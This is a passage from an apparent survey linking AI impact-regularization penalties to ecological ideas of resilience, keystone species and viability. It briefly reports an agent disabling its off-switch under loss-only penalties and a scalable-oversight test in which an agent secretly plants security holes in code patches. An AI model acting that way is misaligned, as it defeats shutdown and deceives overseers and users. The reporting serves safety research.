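In a 2019 revision of their 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues combined three measures (unreachability, relative reachability and attainable utility) with three baselines (starting state, inaction and stepwise inaction). They also varied the discount factor and whether gains counted as well as losses. The agent used tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated value of every action in every state and corrects it by trial and error. It trained for 10,000 episodes in each environment, and the results are averages over 20 runs. A score of 1 means the agent behaved as desired, and 0 means it showed the fault the environment was built to expose.

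| Environment and fault | No penalty | Unreachability | Relative reachability | Attainable utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi: takes the dish off the belt | 0.8 | Passes | Fails with starting state | Fails with starting state |
| Vase: puts the rescued vase back on the belt | 0.98 | Fails with inaction if discounted | Fails with inaction, unless undiscounted and counting losses only | Fails with inaction, less often if counting losses only |
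| Box: pushes the box into the corner | 0 | Fails with every baseline | Passes | Passes |

The failures in Sushi and Box scored 0, and the passes in Box were close to 1. Unreachability passed Sushi by luck, because the starting state was out of reach whatever the agent did, so the penalty was always 1 and did not affect its choices. Relative reachability and attainable utility did best with the stepwise inaction baseline, and undiscounted relative reachability that counted only losses also did well with the inaction baseline. In another test, with an off-switch and the inaction baseline, the agent disabled the switch under both measures when they counted only losses, but not when they also counted gains.

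These results show that the measures can work as intended, but each environment was built around one fault that Krakovna and colleagues had already identified. They also chose the penalty weight β that scored best on the designer's true preferences, which the agent could not see. A designer who could calculate that score would have little need for an impact penalty. In 2020 they used a more realistic rule, choosing the largest β at which the agent still completed its task.

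That later study included a puzzle in which the agent collects coins and can trap boxes against walls, with a two-box version and a larger three-box version. Agents rewarded for being able to return to the start trapped every box in both versions, as did agents with no extra reward, because picking up a coin had already made the start unreachable. Agents with the exact future-task reward trapped none in the smaller puzzle, but the exact method ran out of memory on the larger one. Agents using a neural network to estimate the reward trapped an average of 0.53 boxes in the smaller puzzle and 1.04 in the larger.

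### Learning which changes are one-way

Computing relative reachability requires knowing how reachable every state is from every other, and a room with a hundred vases has about 10³⁰ states. *Learning the Arrow of Time* (Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues, 2019) instead trains a function h to increase, on average, as time passes while an agent acts at random. Such an agent breaks vases and never mends them, so states with more broken vases come later and get higher values. The penalty for a step is β × max(0, h(next state) − h(current state)). Breaking a hundred vases therefore incurs about a hundred times the penalty for breaking one, and the designer needs no baseline or causal model.

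The random agent is a weak point because it explores complicated environments poorly. A skilled agent would cause a different problem, because if the data came from someone who mends pottery, h would rise as vases became whole. The formula also has no baseline, so it penalizes the agent for one-way changes it did not cause.

Natural recovery is one of these changes. Suppose h is trained on many model lakes that start at different phosphorus levels and settle without further storms. Each lake only moves towards its attractor, so h rises as a lake clears. An agent in charge of a lake recovering from a storm would receive a penalty at every step.

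### Attainable utility since 2025

The gridworld agents belong to an earlier period of AI, but researchers have adapted the attainable utility penalty to current systems. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, use it to restrain language-model agents. Weaker models, called overseers, score each action the agent proposes and also a cautious default, such as deferring to a person. The system then chooses the action with the highest value of

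U(a) − λ × Σ |qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(default)|

where U is the agent's own score for the action and qᵢ is the score from overseer i.

Overman and Bayati's main addition is a way to set λ during use. After each action, λ changes by η × (loss − α), where the loss is 1 if the action turned out to be a violation and 0 if not, α is the violation rate the designer will accept, and η is a step size. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, a violation raises λ by 0.285 and a safe action lowers it by 0.015, so λ has no net change when 1 action in 20, or 5%, is a violation. They proved that the long-run violation rate stays at or below α for any sequence of situations if the default is always safe and the overseers score every other action at least slightly differently from it.

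One test used 300 real software problems. An agent wrote three patches for each, and each time there was a 50% chance that it had secret instructions to put a security hole in the most thorough one. Always choosing that patch solved 29% of the problems but let through a hole in 55% of cases. With α at 0.05, holes got through in only 5.0% of cases, but the agent solved about half as many problems (14.3%). Always choosing the most minimal patch solved 12.0%. In a text adventure game, however, a target of 15% cut ethical violations from 21.5% to 12.7% with no loss of reward.

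The method keeps the form of the attainable utility penalty, but the overseers judge the patch itself, so the penalty no longer measures what the agent could still achieve afterwards. The method also needs someone to recognise each violation soon after it happens. Overman and Bayati add that controlling a long-run rate is not well suited to very rare catastrophes. The slow weakening of a lake would also be hard to prevent this way, because no single step would register as a violation.

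Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses attainable utility in proofs about corrigibility (an AI's acceptance of correction and shutdown). The agent has five ranked objectives: deferring to people, keeping the off-switch working, telling the truth, having a low impact and doing its task. They are weighted so that no gain on the task can outweigh a failure on the others. Nayebi proved that, in a one-round game with an off-switch, an agent following the best policy always waits for approval. For longer games, Nayebi bounded the probability of a safety failure, and this bound grows with the errors in what the agent has learned.

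The low-impact objective is the average change in the expected value of a set of auxiliary utilities, given the agent's uncertainty about the world. Each of these utilities describes a single state, whereas Turner and colleagues count the reward an agent could collect from that state onward. The penalty is therefore closer to state deviation over a chosen set of features, unless the designer builds the future into a utility, as Nayebi does with whether the off-switch still works.

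*Revisable by Design* (2026) classifies software actions by how an agent could undo them: some change nothing, some have an exact inverse, some can only be compensated for, and some have no remedy. It argues that better planning cannot make an action already taken easier to undo, so developers have to change the tools. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) also considers the resources needed for recovery, which can be large even when recovery is certain. It calculates both the successful recovery that uses the fewest resources and the worst case, and suggests that an agent should consult a person if the worst case has no acceptable limit.

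Reversibility labels for agents' actions are not yet dependable. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sorted 536 agent tools into five classes of reversibility. Their draft labels differed from the tools' own annotations for 118 of the 481 tools they could compare. In their experiments, recovery depended on whether anyone had saved the earlier state and on what had changed since.

### Whose options?

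In their original forms, all these measures count what the agent itself could still do. Suppose a robot takes the only hammer from a shared toolshed and carries it around all day. The robot has lost almost nothing, since it can use or return the hammer at any time, but nobody else can build anything. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar example and gives its agent an extra reward for the value that others can expect to obtain from the state it leaves behind. The measures can also overstate harm because, as *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) points out, another agent may be able to reverse what the first one cannot. And if an agent builds a second agent to act for it, a penalty on the first agent's abilities may miss the power it has gained. Turner and Multicore list this problem among the field's topics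 in *Impact Regularization*.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) counts people's options instead. For each goal a person might have, it estimates the discounted probability C that the person would achieve it, given how people actually behave. Someone who doesn't know how to restore a deleted file has therefore lost that option, even if the file could in theory be restored. A person's power is log₂ ΣC², where the sum is over all the goals. Someone who can achieve any of four goals for certain has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of power, and someone with a 50% chance at each has log₂ 1 = 0. The total across people gives more weight to those with the least power. The paper derives the formulas and works through simple situations, but does not test them on a trained agent.

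Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, examines the affected person's options in a small simulated world. A person asks for water, but the water is poisoned, and the agent has two steps to bring it. If the agent spends the first step on its own task, it has hurt nobody yet, but it no longer has time to replace the water and serve it. Balogh grades each action by the least harm the agent can still guarantee afterwards, so this delay scores 0.2 out of 1 and replacing the water scores 1.

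Even if an agent counts other people's options, its designer must still choose which options matter. Relative reachability gives every state the same weight, so an agent that permanently disarms a bomb is penalized for ruling out all the states in which the bomb explodes. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states by how much people value being able to reach them, and learning the weights from human feedback. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues want the agent to consider processes such as climate and waterways as well as other agents. But a lake has no reward function, so a designer would have to write one and decide what condition the lake should be in.

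Systems that repair themselves pose a further difficulty. Reachability is a maximum over policies, so it measures what an agent could restore by acting, not what the system would restore if left alone. The inaction rollouts used with the stepwise baseline reduce this gap. The penalty averages reachability over the rollout, so it is smaller for a disturbance that the lake would soon clear by itself. But reachability at each moment still depends on the best the agent could do from there.

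Suppose the agent controls the fertiliser around the model lake, with b at 0.52, and lets the lake flip. The agent can restore the clear water by holding the inflow below 0.0196 for long enough. With γ = 1, the clear lake is still fully reachable, so the agent receives no penalty for the flip, even though the lake would stay turbid indefinitely at its old inflow. An agent with no control over the farms would receive a large penalty for the same flip. Before a flip, an agent that raises the inflow from 0.05 to 0.07 loses no options as long as it can lower the inflow again before a storm comes, but a smaller storm can now tip the lake.

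## Harm as lost resilience: the ecologists' case

The agent changed the water only slightly when it raised the lake's inflow from 0.05 to 0.07, and it can lower the inflow again. Meanwhile, the smallest dose of phosphorus that would tip the lake has fallen from 0.453 to 0.165. If harm is lost resilience, this fall is the harm, and it has already happened even if no storm ever comes. Ecologists came to this view by studying fisheries, forests and grasslands that collapsed after long periods when nothing seemed wrong.

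### Stability and resilience

Holling (1973), in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, contrasted two ways of judging a changing system. An engineer who designs a device for a narrow range of known conditions wants constant performance, and so looks at how far and how often the device departs from it. Wild populations face unforeseeable conditions, and their numbers may vary enormously from year to year. Holling thought it mattered more whether these populations and the relationships between them persisted than whether their numbers stayed constant.

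Holling separated two properties that ecologists had called by one name. Stability is the ability to return to an equilibrium after a temporary disturbance, and a system is more stable the faster it returns and the less it fluctuates. Resilience is the ability to absorb change and still keep the same relationships between populations. A system can have high resilience and low stability, or the reverse.

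Most models of the time could not show the difference, because their populations returned to equilibrium from every starting point or from none. One of Holling's simulations of predators and prey added several realistic features, including a minimum density below which the prey could not reproduce. The equilibrium then had a limited basin of attraction. Prey died out if they fell below the minimum, but also if they started out too numerous, because the swings that followed eventually carried them below it. Studying only small disturbances near the equilibrium would not have revealed either danger.

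The trout of Lake Michigan seem to have had this kind of hidden limit. Fishers caught about six million pounds a year from 1898 to 1940. Catches then rose for four years, and by the 1950s the trout were nearly extinct. The trigger was probably the sea lamprey, a predator that had spread through the Great Lakes after the Welland Canal was built, but there were still very few lampreys at the time. Holling argued that decades of heavy fishing had left the trout unable to absorb even a small number of extra deaths, and that some other event would have finished them if the lamprey had not. The catch records cannot prove this, since nobody knows how a lightly fished population would have coped with the lamprey. If Holling was right, the fishing was doing harm throughout four decades of steady catches.

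### The spruce budworm

Holling's most famous example is a forest that survives by repeatedly losing many of its trees to the spruce budworm, a moth whose caterpillars feed on conifers in eastern Canada. When Holling wrote, researchers there had been studying the moth intensively for 28 years. It had broken out six times since the early 1700s and was extremely rare between outbreaks.

Between outbreaks, balsam fir gradually crowds out spruce and birch until old fir dominates the forest. Predators and parasites keep the budworm scarce, but their own numbers can grow only so far. An outbreak requires both plenty of mature fir and several unusually dry years. When these coincide, the budworm multiplies faster than its enemies can eat it. The outbreak destroys most of the mature fir but does less damage to the spruce and none to the birch, and it leaves a dense growth of young trees. With so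 many trees dead, the budworm population collapses and its enemies regain control. The young fir then begins to crowd out the other trees again.

Without the outbreaks, competition from the fir would eliminate the spruce and birch. The fir survives because it regenerates so well, and each new generation feeds a later generation of budworm. Holling concluded that the forest community is highly unstable, and that it is "because of this instability that it has an enormous resilience".

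A measure of harm based on how much the forest has changed since last year would count every budworm outbreak as a disaster. Thresholds do not give a simple answer either. Holling considered describing the whole history as one large cycle, but preferred to say that the budworm population normally stays in a basin of attraction around a low equilibrium and that chance weather occasionally lets it escape. On that description, the budworm population crosses a threshold in every outbreak, while the forest community persists. Designers who want to penalise an agent for crossing thresholds must first decide which system has to stay within its basin, and over how many years.

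Holling also cited Watt's analysis of thirty years of records on every major forest insect in Canada. Insect populations fluctuated more in extreme climates than in mild ones, but they also withstood exceptional weather better. This fits the budworm case, but it does not show that fluctuation produces resilience. Insects in harsh regions may have evolved to survive harsh years, and Holling himself attributed the balance between stability and resilience to evolutionary history.

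### When managers remove the fluctuations

Holling (1996) renamed the distinction in *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience*. Engineering resilience is a system's resistance to disturbance near an equilibrium and its speed of return to that equilibrium, which is roughly what Holling had called stability in 1973. Ecological resilience is the size of disturbance a system can absorb before different variables and processes start to control its behaviour. Holling warned that managers who increase engineering resilience often reduce ecological resilience.

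In the 1950s and 1960s, foresters in eastern Canada sprayed insecticide to control the budworm. More trees survived, and the pulp industry built more mills. But the spraying also sustained moderate infestations across large areas of increasingly uniform, partly protected foliage. Holling thought an outbreak there could now be more intense and more extensive than any before it.

The crisis Holling describes in New Brunswick was a shortage of wood. Spraying became more expensive as oil prices rose and the public objected to the pesticides, while persistent feeding by the budworm weakened the mature stands. In the late 1970s a forest inventory showed that the existing mills would not have enough trees, and a new law reorganised logging licences and forest management. Past harvests had contributed to the shortage, so the shortage is only partial evidence that spraying had made the forest lose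 its resilience.

The mechanism is clearer in the dry grasslands of eastern and southern Africa. Some grasses there have deep roots and survive drought. Others grow faster and feed animals better, but die more easily when the rain fails. Wild herds graze an area intensely and then leave it to recover. The deep-rooted grasses do better during these visits and the fast-growing ones do better between them, so both kinds survive. Ranchers usually keep a moderate number of cattle on the land all the time, which gives the fast-growing grasses a permanent advantage. The land becomes more productive, but a drought it could once have withstood may now turn it into shrubland. The harm comes from the timing of the grazing, so an agent penalised only for heavy grazing would have no reason to avoid causing it.

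Holling himself raised birds and mammals as a possible counterexample to the idea that steadiness is always dangerous. They keep their body temperature within a narrow band that is close to lethal, and they use ten times as much energy as cold-blooded animals to do it. Holling collected data on the range of internal temperatures that different animals can survive, which was about 40 °C for cold-blooded land animals, 30 °C for cold-blooded water animals and 20 °C for birds and mammals. He took this as confirmation that reducing variability inevitably reduces resilience in the part of a system that is being regulated. But three groups that differ in many other ways are not enough to show that this is inevitable.

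Birds and mammals flourish anyway, for two reasons that Holling thought managers could learn from. Five overlapping mechanisms control their temperature, so they do not depend on any single mechanism. A steady internal temperature also lets them live in places and stay active in weather that would stop a cold-blooded animal. They have given up resilience in body temperature and gained it elsewhere. By this reasoning, an agent that holds something steady has not necessarily done harm, and the designer has to look at what happens to the rest of the system.

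### Disturbance on a normal scale

Managers can use Holling's argument to predict what is likely to fail, but it does not explain why weakening a forest would be wrong if nobody needed the wood. The American conservationist Aldo Leopold gave such an explanation in 1949, in an essay that extended ethics to soils, waters, plants and animals. He proposed judging an action by whether it helps preserve "the integrity, stability, and beauty of the biotic community".

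Leopold wrote when ecologists believed that nature tended towards a static balance. In *The land ethic*, Callicott asked whether Leopold's principle could survive now that ecologists see constant change and disturbance as normal. Under Callicott's revision, an action is right if it tends to disturb the biotic community "only at normal spatial and temporal scales".

Scale distinguishes changes that otherwise look alike. Species have always died out, but the current rate of extinction is far above normal. The climate has warmed before, but people may now be warming it at an unprecedented rate. Tornadoes often flatten trees, but only in small, scattered places, while droughts affect large regions but are less frequent. Industrial forestry, farming and drift-net fishing are frequent, widespread and regular, a combination that Callicott thinks ecosystems have never experienced in their evolution.

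Callicott's test would be easier to apply than Holling's, because it requires a record of past disturbances rather than a map of thresholds. There is some reason to expect the two tests to agree, since a system that has lasted for thousands of years has presumably survived the usual disturbances many times, but they can disagree. Suppose storms regularly wash a dose of 0.4 into the model lake. Once the inflow is 0.07, an agent that released one more dose of that size would tip the lake, although the dose was no larger than usual. Similarly, an agent that felled as many trees as tornadoes do would double the total loss. An unprecedented disturbance, on the other hand, might do no lasting damage.

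*Deriving Moral Considerability from Leopold's A Sand County Almanac* (Dixon, 2016) argues that Callicott's interpretation is not fully faithful to Leopold. On Dixon's reading, Leopold cared most about the health of the land, meaning its capacity for self-renewal, and saw integrity, stability and beauty as signs of that health. Leopold compared human damage to a disease from which the land recovers, but with less complexity and less capacity to support life. This is close to the idea of a regime shift, and it makes Leopold's original principle closer to a resilience principle than Callicott's revision is.

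Several philosophers objected that an ethic centred on the biotic community would justify killing most of humanity, because such a large human population threatens that community. Callicott replied that Leopold meant to add to people's existing duties, not replace them. When duties conflict, Callicott puts those to closer and older communities first, unless a much stronger interest is at stake on the other side. In a dispute over logging in the old forests of the American Northwest, he judged the survival of the forest and its spotted owls a stronger interest than the loggers' jobs, which other work could replace. An impact penalty would need a number for each such judgment, but Callicott's principles give only a ranking.

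### Formulas for resilience

In 1973, Holling proposed two measures of resilience, picturing an ecosystem's state as a ball in a hollow. One is the area of the hollow, which helps determine whether a chance push will carry the ball out. The other is the height of the lowest point on the rim, which indicates how much conditions must change before the ball leaves without a push. Holling admitted that scientists would rarely know enough about an ecosystem to calculate either, and suggested estimating the probability of extinction from population counts instead.

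Researchers have since defined many more measures of resilience. In *Computing resilience measures in dynamical systems*, Morr, Kuehn and Datseris (2026) collected a range of them and wrote software that estimates them together from a system's equations. Four measures cover the main differences, and the model lake is simple enough that all four can be calculated by hand.

**Return time** is a measure of engineering resilience:

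return time = −1/λ

Here λ is the dominant eigenvalue, the rate at which the slowest-fading small disturbance grows or shrinks. It is negative at a stable equilibrium. With only one variable, it is the slope of dx/dt at the equilibrium, which for the lake is

λ = −b + 2x/(1 + x²)²

With b at 0.52 and an inflow of 0.05, the clear lake has λ = −0.275 and a return time of 3.6, so a small excess of phosphorus shrinks to about 37% of its size in 3.6 units of the model's time. At an inflow of 0.07, λ is −0.096 and the return time is 10.4. The calculation uses only the system's behaviour very close to equilibrium, so it contains no information about where the threshold is. Scientists can sometimes estimate this behaviour from natural fluctuations.

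**Distance to the threshold**, which Morr and colleagues call the minimal critical shock, is the smallest displacement that takes the system out of its basin. Calculating it requires knowing where the basin ends in every direction. If the system has several variables, it also requires a common scale that sets, for example, how many tonnes of phosphorus count as equal to the loss of a thousand fish.

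**Basin stability** is the probability that the system returns after a random disturbance:

basin stability = μ(B)

where B is the basin of attraction and μ is the probability distribution of the states in which disturbances leave the system. In practice, researchers start a simulation from many random states and count how often it returns. This requires a model that remains accurate far from equilibrium, and a realistic distribution of disturbances.

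**Survivability** comes from Hellmann, Schultz and colleagues (2015), in *Survivability of Deterministic Dynamical Systems*. It is the probability that a disturbed system stays within acceptable limits the whole time:

S(t) = μ(starting states from which the system stays in X⁺ from time 0 to time t)

where X⁺ is the set of desirable states. Someone has to choose X⁺, but nobody has to identify attractors or thresholds. Like basin stability, it is practical for systems with many variables, because the sampling error depends only on the number of simulations. With 300 of them, the standard error is at most 0.03.

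As before, the table assumes that all storms between 0 and 0.6 are equally likely. For survivability, it also assumes a phosphorus limit of 0.5 and a long period.

| Measure for the clear lake | Inflow 0.05 | Inflow 0.07 |
|---|---|---|
| Return time | 3.6 | 10.4 |
| Distance to the threshold | 0.453 | 0.165 |
| Basin stability | 75.5% | 27.5% |
| Survivability | 62% | 27.5% |

Resilience falls on all four measures. At the lower inflow, survivability is below basin stability because some storms push phosphorus above the limit of 0.5 even though the lake later recovers. At the higher inflow, the threshold for recovery is only 0.401, so phosphorus stays within the limit in every storm from which the lake recovers.

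Basin stability describes a single disturbance. The exit probability, the chance that the system leaves its regime within a set time, also depends on how many disturbances occur. With two storms far enough apart for the lake to settle between them, the exit probability is 43% at the lower inflow and 92% at the higher one.

### Disagreements between the measures

The agreement in the table does not hold in general, even for this lake. At an inflow of 0.05, the return time is 3.6 in the clear state and 6.0 in the turbid state. The clear state is 0.453 from the threshold, however, and the turbid state is 0.735 from it. The clear lake therefore has more engineering resilience, and the turbid lake has more ecological resilience if distance to the threshold is the measure. (None of these numbers says which state anyone would want.)

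When a system has only one regime, survivability can fall to zero while basin stability stays at 100%. In the lake with b at 0.7, tripling the inflow raised phosphorus from 0.08 to 0.5 but left basin stability at 100%. If swimmers need phosphorus to stay below 0.3, survivability falls from 37% to zero, because the attractor is now above that limit.

Hellmann and colleagues found a similar gap in a model of the carbon cycle. As people removed more carbon from the land, basin stability stayed constant over a wide range, because the model always ended up at its only attractor. Survivability fell, however, because more and more simulations passed through a desert state with almost no carbon left on land. The vegetation would eventually have recovered, but civilisation would have collapsed first.

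They also simulated the Scandinavian power grid as a network of 236 nodes. They disturbed one node at a time and recorded how often all nodes stayed within a frequency limit. This measure, called survivability, had no significant correlation with basin stability across the nodes. The limit was about twenty times wider than the usual one for large grids, so the numbers do not describe ordinary operation. The lack of correlation still matters for protecting a grid, because equipment may trip during a swing from which the grid would later have recovered.

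Even a single definition can be applied in different ways. Hellmann and colleagues mostly use a version of survivability that ignores disturbances large enough to break the limit immediately. Under that version, the figures in the table would be 100% and 62% instead of 62% and 27.5%.

Measures of resilience can also move in opposite directions as a collapse approaches. Morr and colleagues studied a simple model of the Atlantic current system that brings warm water to northern Europe. As more fresh water enters the North Atlantic, the basin of the strong current shrinks to nothing and the return time grows without limit. The median time simulations take to recover from large disturbances also rises at first, but it drops sharply just before the collapse. They suggest that the starting points with the slowest recoveries have by then fallen outside the basin, so they no longer count towards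 the median. An agent rewarded for a shorter median recovery time would therefore score better just before the current collapsed.

One response is to combine several measures. Kuhn and Wrzaczek (2024), in *A model-based measure for the resilience of resource use*, multiply three terms: whether the system can still reach its target, how soon it would do so, and the expected time until the next shock. They then add the system's expected resilience after future shocks. In their example, a shock halves a growing resource stock. The stock dies out if the shock comes at time 8, but if it comes at time 12, the stock recovers, taking about 44 units of time to come close to its target. The index depends on the target, the harvesting rule and the weight given to slow recovery, all of which the user has to choose.

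The vocabulary was already confused by 1997. In *Babel, or the ecological stability discussions*, Grimm and Wissel (1997) counted 163 definitions of 70 terms connected with ecological stability. They thought these came down to three properties: staying essentially unchanged, returning after a temporary disturbance, and persisting through time. A penalty on state deviation protects the first property, and a penalty on return time protects the second. Holling's resilience belongs with the third. Grimm and Wissel advised ecologists to ask which property a particular system has in a particular situation, and to distrust general statements about stability. Similarly, a designer who wants an agent to "preserve resilience" cannot specify what to penalise without first naming the system, the disturbances and the period of time.

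### Safe by default or safe under management

The four measures describe what a system does by itself after a disturbance. Many lakes and forests also have managers who can respond, and a measure that ignores them may exaggerate the danger. Viability theory, a branch of control theory, takes them into account. Its central concept is the viability kernel, the set of states from which some policy can keep the system within bounds forever:

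Viab(X⁺) = all states in X⁺ from which some policy keeps the system in X⁺ at all later times

Calculating the kernel requires a model of the system, the bounds X⁺ and a list of everything the managers can do. It does not require a distribution of disturbances, but the kernel also gives no probabilities.

In *Topology of sustainable management of dynamical systems with desirable states*, Heitzig, Kittel and colleagues (2016) used related ideas to sort the states of a system by how safe they are and how much management they need. In *Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management to Estimate Qualitatively Different Regions*, Kittel, Koch and colleagues (2017) restated the scheme in terms of viability kernels so that existing algorithms could compute it. They distinguish the default dynamics, which is what happens when nobody intervenes, from the options open to managers. A shelter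 is the viability kernel under the default dynamics alone, where a system stays desirable without help. The manageable region is the kernel when managers may use all their options. They illustrate this with ducklings on a river. In the nest, which is the shelter, the ducklings are safe without effort. In the water around it, they are safe only if they swim against the current, and once they go over a waterfall they cannot swim back up.

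Suppose people want the model lake's phosphorus to stay at or below 1. The inflow is 0.07 by default, and managers can cut it to 0.03 but no further. With b at 0.52, the lake has four regions.

| Phosphorus | Region | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.401 | Shelter | Stays below 1 without management |
| 0.401 to 0.75 | Glade | Passes 1 unless managers cut the inflow, which can bring it back to the shelter |
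| 0.75 to 1 | Abyss | Passes 1 whatever managers do, and never returns |
| Above 1 | Trench | Never returns to 1 or below |

The shelter and the glade together make up the manageable region. When the agent raises the default inflow from 0.05 to 0.07, the upper end of the shelter falls from 0.579 to 0.401, but the manageable region still ends at 0.75. The states between 0.401 and 0.579 therefore change from shelter to glade. The lake no longer recovers from them by itself, which is a loss under a measure of resilience, but not under a measure of reachability that assumes the best policy, because managers can still bring the lake back. The sorting includes both facts and shows that recovery from these states now depends on somebody noticing the problem and being able to cut the inflow in time.

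Sometimes a system can stay desirable only under permanent management, and can reach a shelter only by first passing through an undesirable condition. Kittel and colleagues use "lake" as a metaphor for the region of such states, and call the resulting choice the lake dilemma. The foresters who sprayed against the budworm faced a similar choice between continuing to spray and accepting an outbreak and the loss of much of the fir. The comparison is imperfect, since the new forest would also grow old and become vulnerable. It also assumes the mills' view of which states are desirable. If the desirable states are simply those in which fir, spruce, birch and budworm all persist, the unsprayed forest was in a shelter from the beginning.

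These regions are hard to compute for large systems. Kittel and colleagues used an algorithm that divides the possible states into a grid, and applied it to a model with three variables: atmospheric carbon, economic output and knowledge about renewable energy. A grid with 100 steps per variable has a million cells for three variables, but 10²⁰ for ten. Sampling works for larger systems, but it estimates the probability that a system following fixed rules will stay within bounds, and does not search for the best policy.

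Recent AI research uses the same kind of set to protect a person's future. In Balogh's small simulated world, an agent has to bring clean water to someone in time. The method starts with all the states of this world and removes every state in which the agent has no action that both keeps harm at or below a chosen level and leads only to states still in the set. It repeats this until no more states can be removed. Balogh proved that the agent can guarantee that harm stays at or below the chosen level forever if and only if it starts in the remaining set. A veto then blocks any action that would give up the best guarantee still available, however much reward the action would bring.

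Agents with this protection caused no avoidable harm in 486 test episodes. When Balogh limited the veto to immediate harm, agents delayed until it was too late to help. The guarantee requires a correct model of what can follow each action, which is possible in a small artificial world but much harder for a lake. The safe set is also a manageable region, not a shelter, because the agent must keep acting to prevent harm. If it stops, a thirsty person goes without water.

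## Harm as damage to keystone species and processes

To calculate a lake's resilience, someone has to locate its thresholds or simulate it through many storms. Ecologists can also recognise serious damage by asking what the damaged part did for the rest of the system. They call a species a keystone if it is scarce but strongly affects everything around it. If harm is damage to keystones, killing a few sea stars may do more harm than killing a much greater weight of mussels.

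### The sea star and the sea otter

Barnacles, mussels and algae compete for places to attach on the rocks between high and low tide at Mukkaw Bay, in Washington State. The sea star *Pisaster ochraceus* eats many of the barnacles and mussels. In *Food Web Complexity and Species Diversity*, Paine (1966) described what happened when he kept a stretch of shore about 8 metres long and 2 metres high free of *Pisaster* from June 1963. He left an adjacent stretch alone for comparison.

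By September, barnacles occupied 60% to 80% of the available space. By the following June, small mussels and goose barnacles were crowding them out. Most of the algae were disappearing for lack of room, and the chitons and larger limpets had moved away. The number of species fell from 15 to 8, while the adjacent stretch looked the same as before. The losses included species that the sea star never ate, such as a sponge and the sea slug that fed on it.

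A small predatory snail became 10 to 20 times as dense in the cleared area, which probably slowed the mussels but had no apparent effect on diversity. The snail bores into one barnacle at a time and leaves the empty shell in place, whereas a sea star can remove 20 to 60 barnacles at once and open up a patch of rock. Paine had only one cleared plot, and the community was still changing when he published.

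Sea otters have a similar effect on kelp because they eat the sea urchins that graze on it. Estes and Palmisano (1974), in *Sea otters*, compared western Aleutian Islands with and without otters, and concluded that removing otters increases grazing until it destroys the beds of large seaweed. *Sea Otters and Kelp Forests in Alaska* (1995) tested this more widely, with 20 random sample plots at each of 153 sites across five locations with otters and four without. In both the Aleutians and southeast Alaska, the abundance of urchins and kelp differed significantly between locations with and without otters. Because nobody assigned the otters at random, the locations could also have differed in other ways, but the same pattern in two regions makes a coincidence less likely.

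### An index of importance

Forest trees also have a large effect on their surroundings, but there are a great many of them. Power, Tilman and colleagues (1996), in *Challenges in the Quest for Keystones*, define a keystone as a species whose impact is large, and also disproportionately large for its abundance. They measure this with an index of community importance:

CI = [(t before removal − t after removal) / t before removal] × (1/p)

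Here t is a measurable trait of the community, such as its productivity or number of species, and p is the biomass of the removed species as a fraction of the biomass of all the others. In Paine's plot, the number of species fell from 15 to 8, a proportional loss of 0.467. If the sea stars made up 2% of the biomass (an assumed figure), their index is 0.467/0.02, or about 23. A seaweed with p = 0.4 whose removal reduced the number of species by 40% would have an index of 1, meaning its effect is proportional to its abundance.

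A keystone species must have a large total effect as well as a high index. Power and colleagues imagine a cold virus that makes wildebeest sneeze. Its effect might be far out of proportion to its tiny biomass but still make no real difference to the savannah. A distemper virus that killed lions or wild dogs, however, could be a keystone.

Power and colleagues also reviewed three sets of field experiments, including one on seven grazers of young kelp. In all three, most species had almost no effect and a few had strong effects. If this pattern is common, a designer could protect most of what sustains an ecosystem by restricting the agent's effects on only a few species. The agent could change everything else with little penalty, so it would have less reason to do nothing than if all change were penalized.

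### From species to processes

A forest can also change because fires stop or grazing animals no longer pass through. *Cross‐Scale Morphology, Geometry, and Dynamics of Ecosystems* (Holling, 1992) tested the idea that a small set of processes gives ecosystems their structure, each at its own scale. Plant growth and soil formation create patterns from centimetres to tens of metres across. Fire, insect outbreaks, plant disease and flowing water create patterns from hundreds of metres to hundreds of kilometres across, and grazing by large herbivores modifies these patterns further. Slow geological processes shape even larger areas over centuries to millennia.

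Holling reasoned that a landscape built in this way would have distinct textures at only a few scales, and that its animals would therefore fall into clusters of body size with gaps between them. He found such gaps among the birds and mammals of the northern forest and the short-grass prairie. He rejected several other explanations after comparing ecosystems, body plans and diets. But the evidence is indirect, because a gap in body sizes does not show which process maintains the landscape's structure or what would happen if that process stopped.

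Nutrient cycling shows more directly how a process can matter. Pausas and Bond (2020) describe three main routes by which nutrients in land plants become available to plants again: microbes decompose the plants, vertebrates eat them, or wildfires burn them. An agent could block two of these routes in a grassland by putting out every fire and fencing out the herds. It would not have killed any plants or animals, so a penalty on population changes would at first be zero.

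Power and colleagues' index does not apply directly to a process such as fire, which has no biomass to use as p. A designer can instead estimate how much the system changes when the process runs slightly faster or slower. In the model lake, where the phosphorus loss rate b is 0.52, a 10% rise in the inflow from 0.05 narrows the gap between the clear state and the threshold from 0.453 to 0.394. If b falls by 10% instead, perhaps because the outlet is partly blocked, the gap narrows to 0.234. The fall in b therefore reduces the lake's resilience almost four times as much as the rise in inflow.

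### Keystone weights in a penalty

A designer could turn these estimates into a penalty by adding weights to a measure of state deviation:

keystone penalty = Σ wᵢ × |xᵢ(current) − xᵢ(baseline)|

Each xᵢ is the biomass share of a species or the rate of a process, and wᵢ is the estimated effect of a unit change in xᵢ on the rest of the system. For a species, wᵢ can be the absolute value of its community importance. Suppose an agent removes all the sea stars, which are 2% of the biomass. The penalty is 23.3 × 0.02, or about 0.47. If it removes the same biomass of a species with a community importance of 1, the penalty is 0.02. If all wᵢ were equal, the two removals would have the same penalty.

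Relative reachability weights every state equally, so it responds only weakly to keystones, for the same reason that it levels off after the first few broken vases. If no species can return to the shore once lost, losing any one of the 15 has a penalty of 0.5. Losing the sea star along with seven others has a penalty of 0.996, only about twice the penalty for losing a single species on which nothing else depends.

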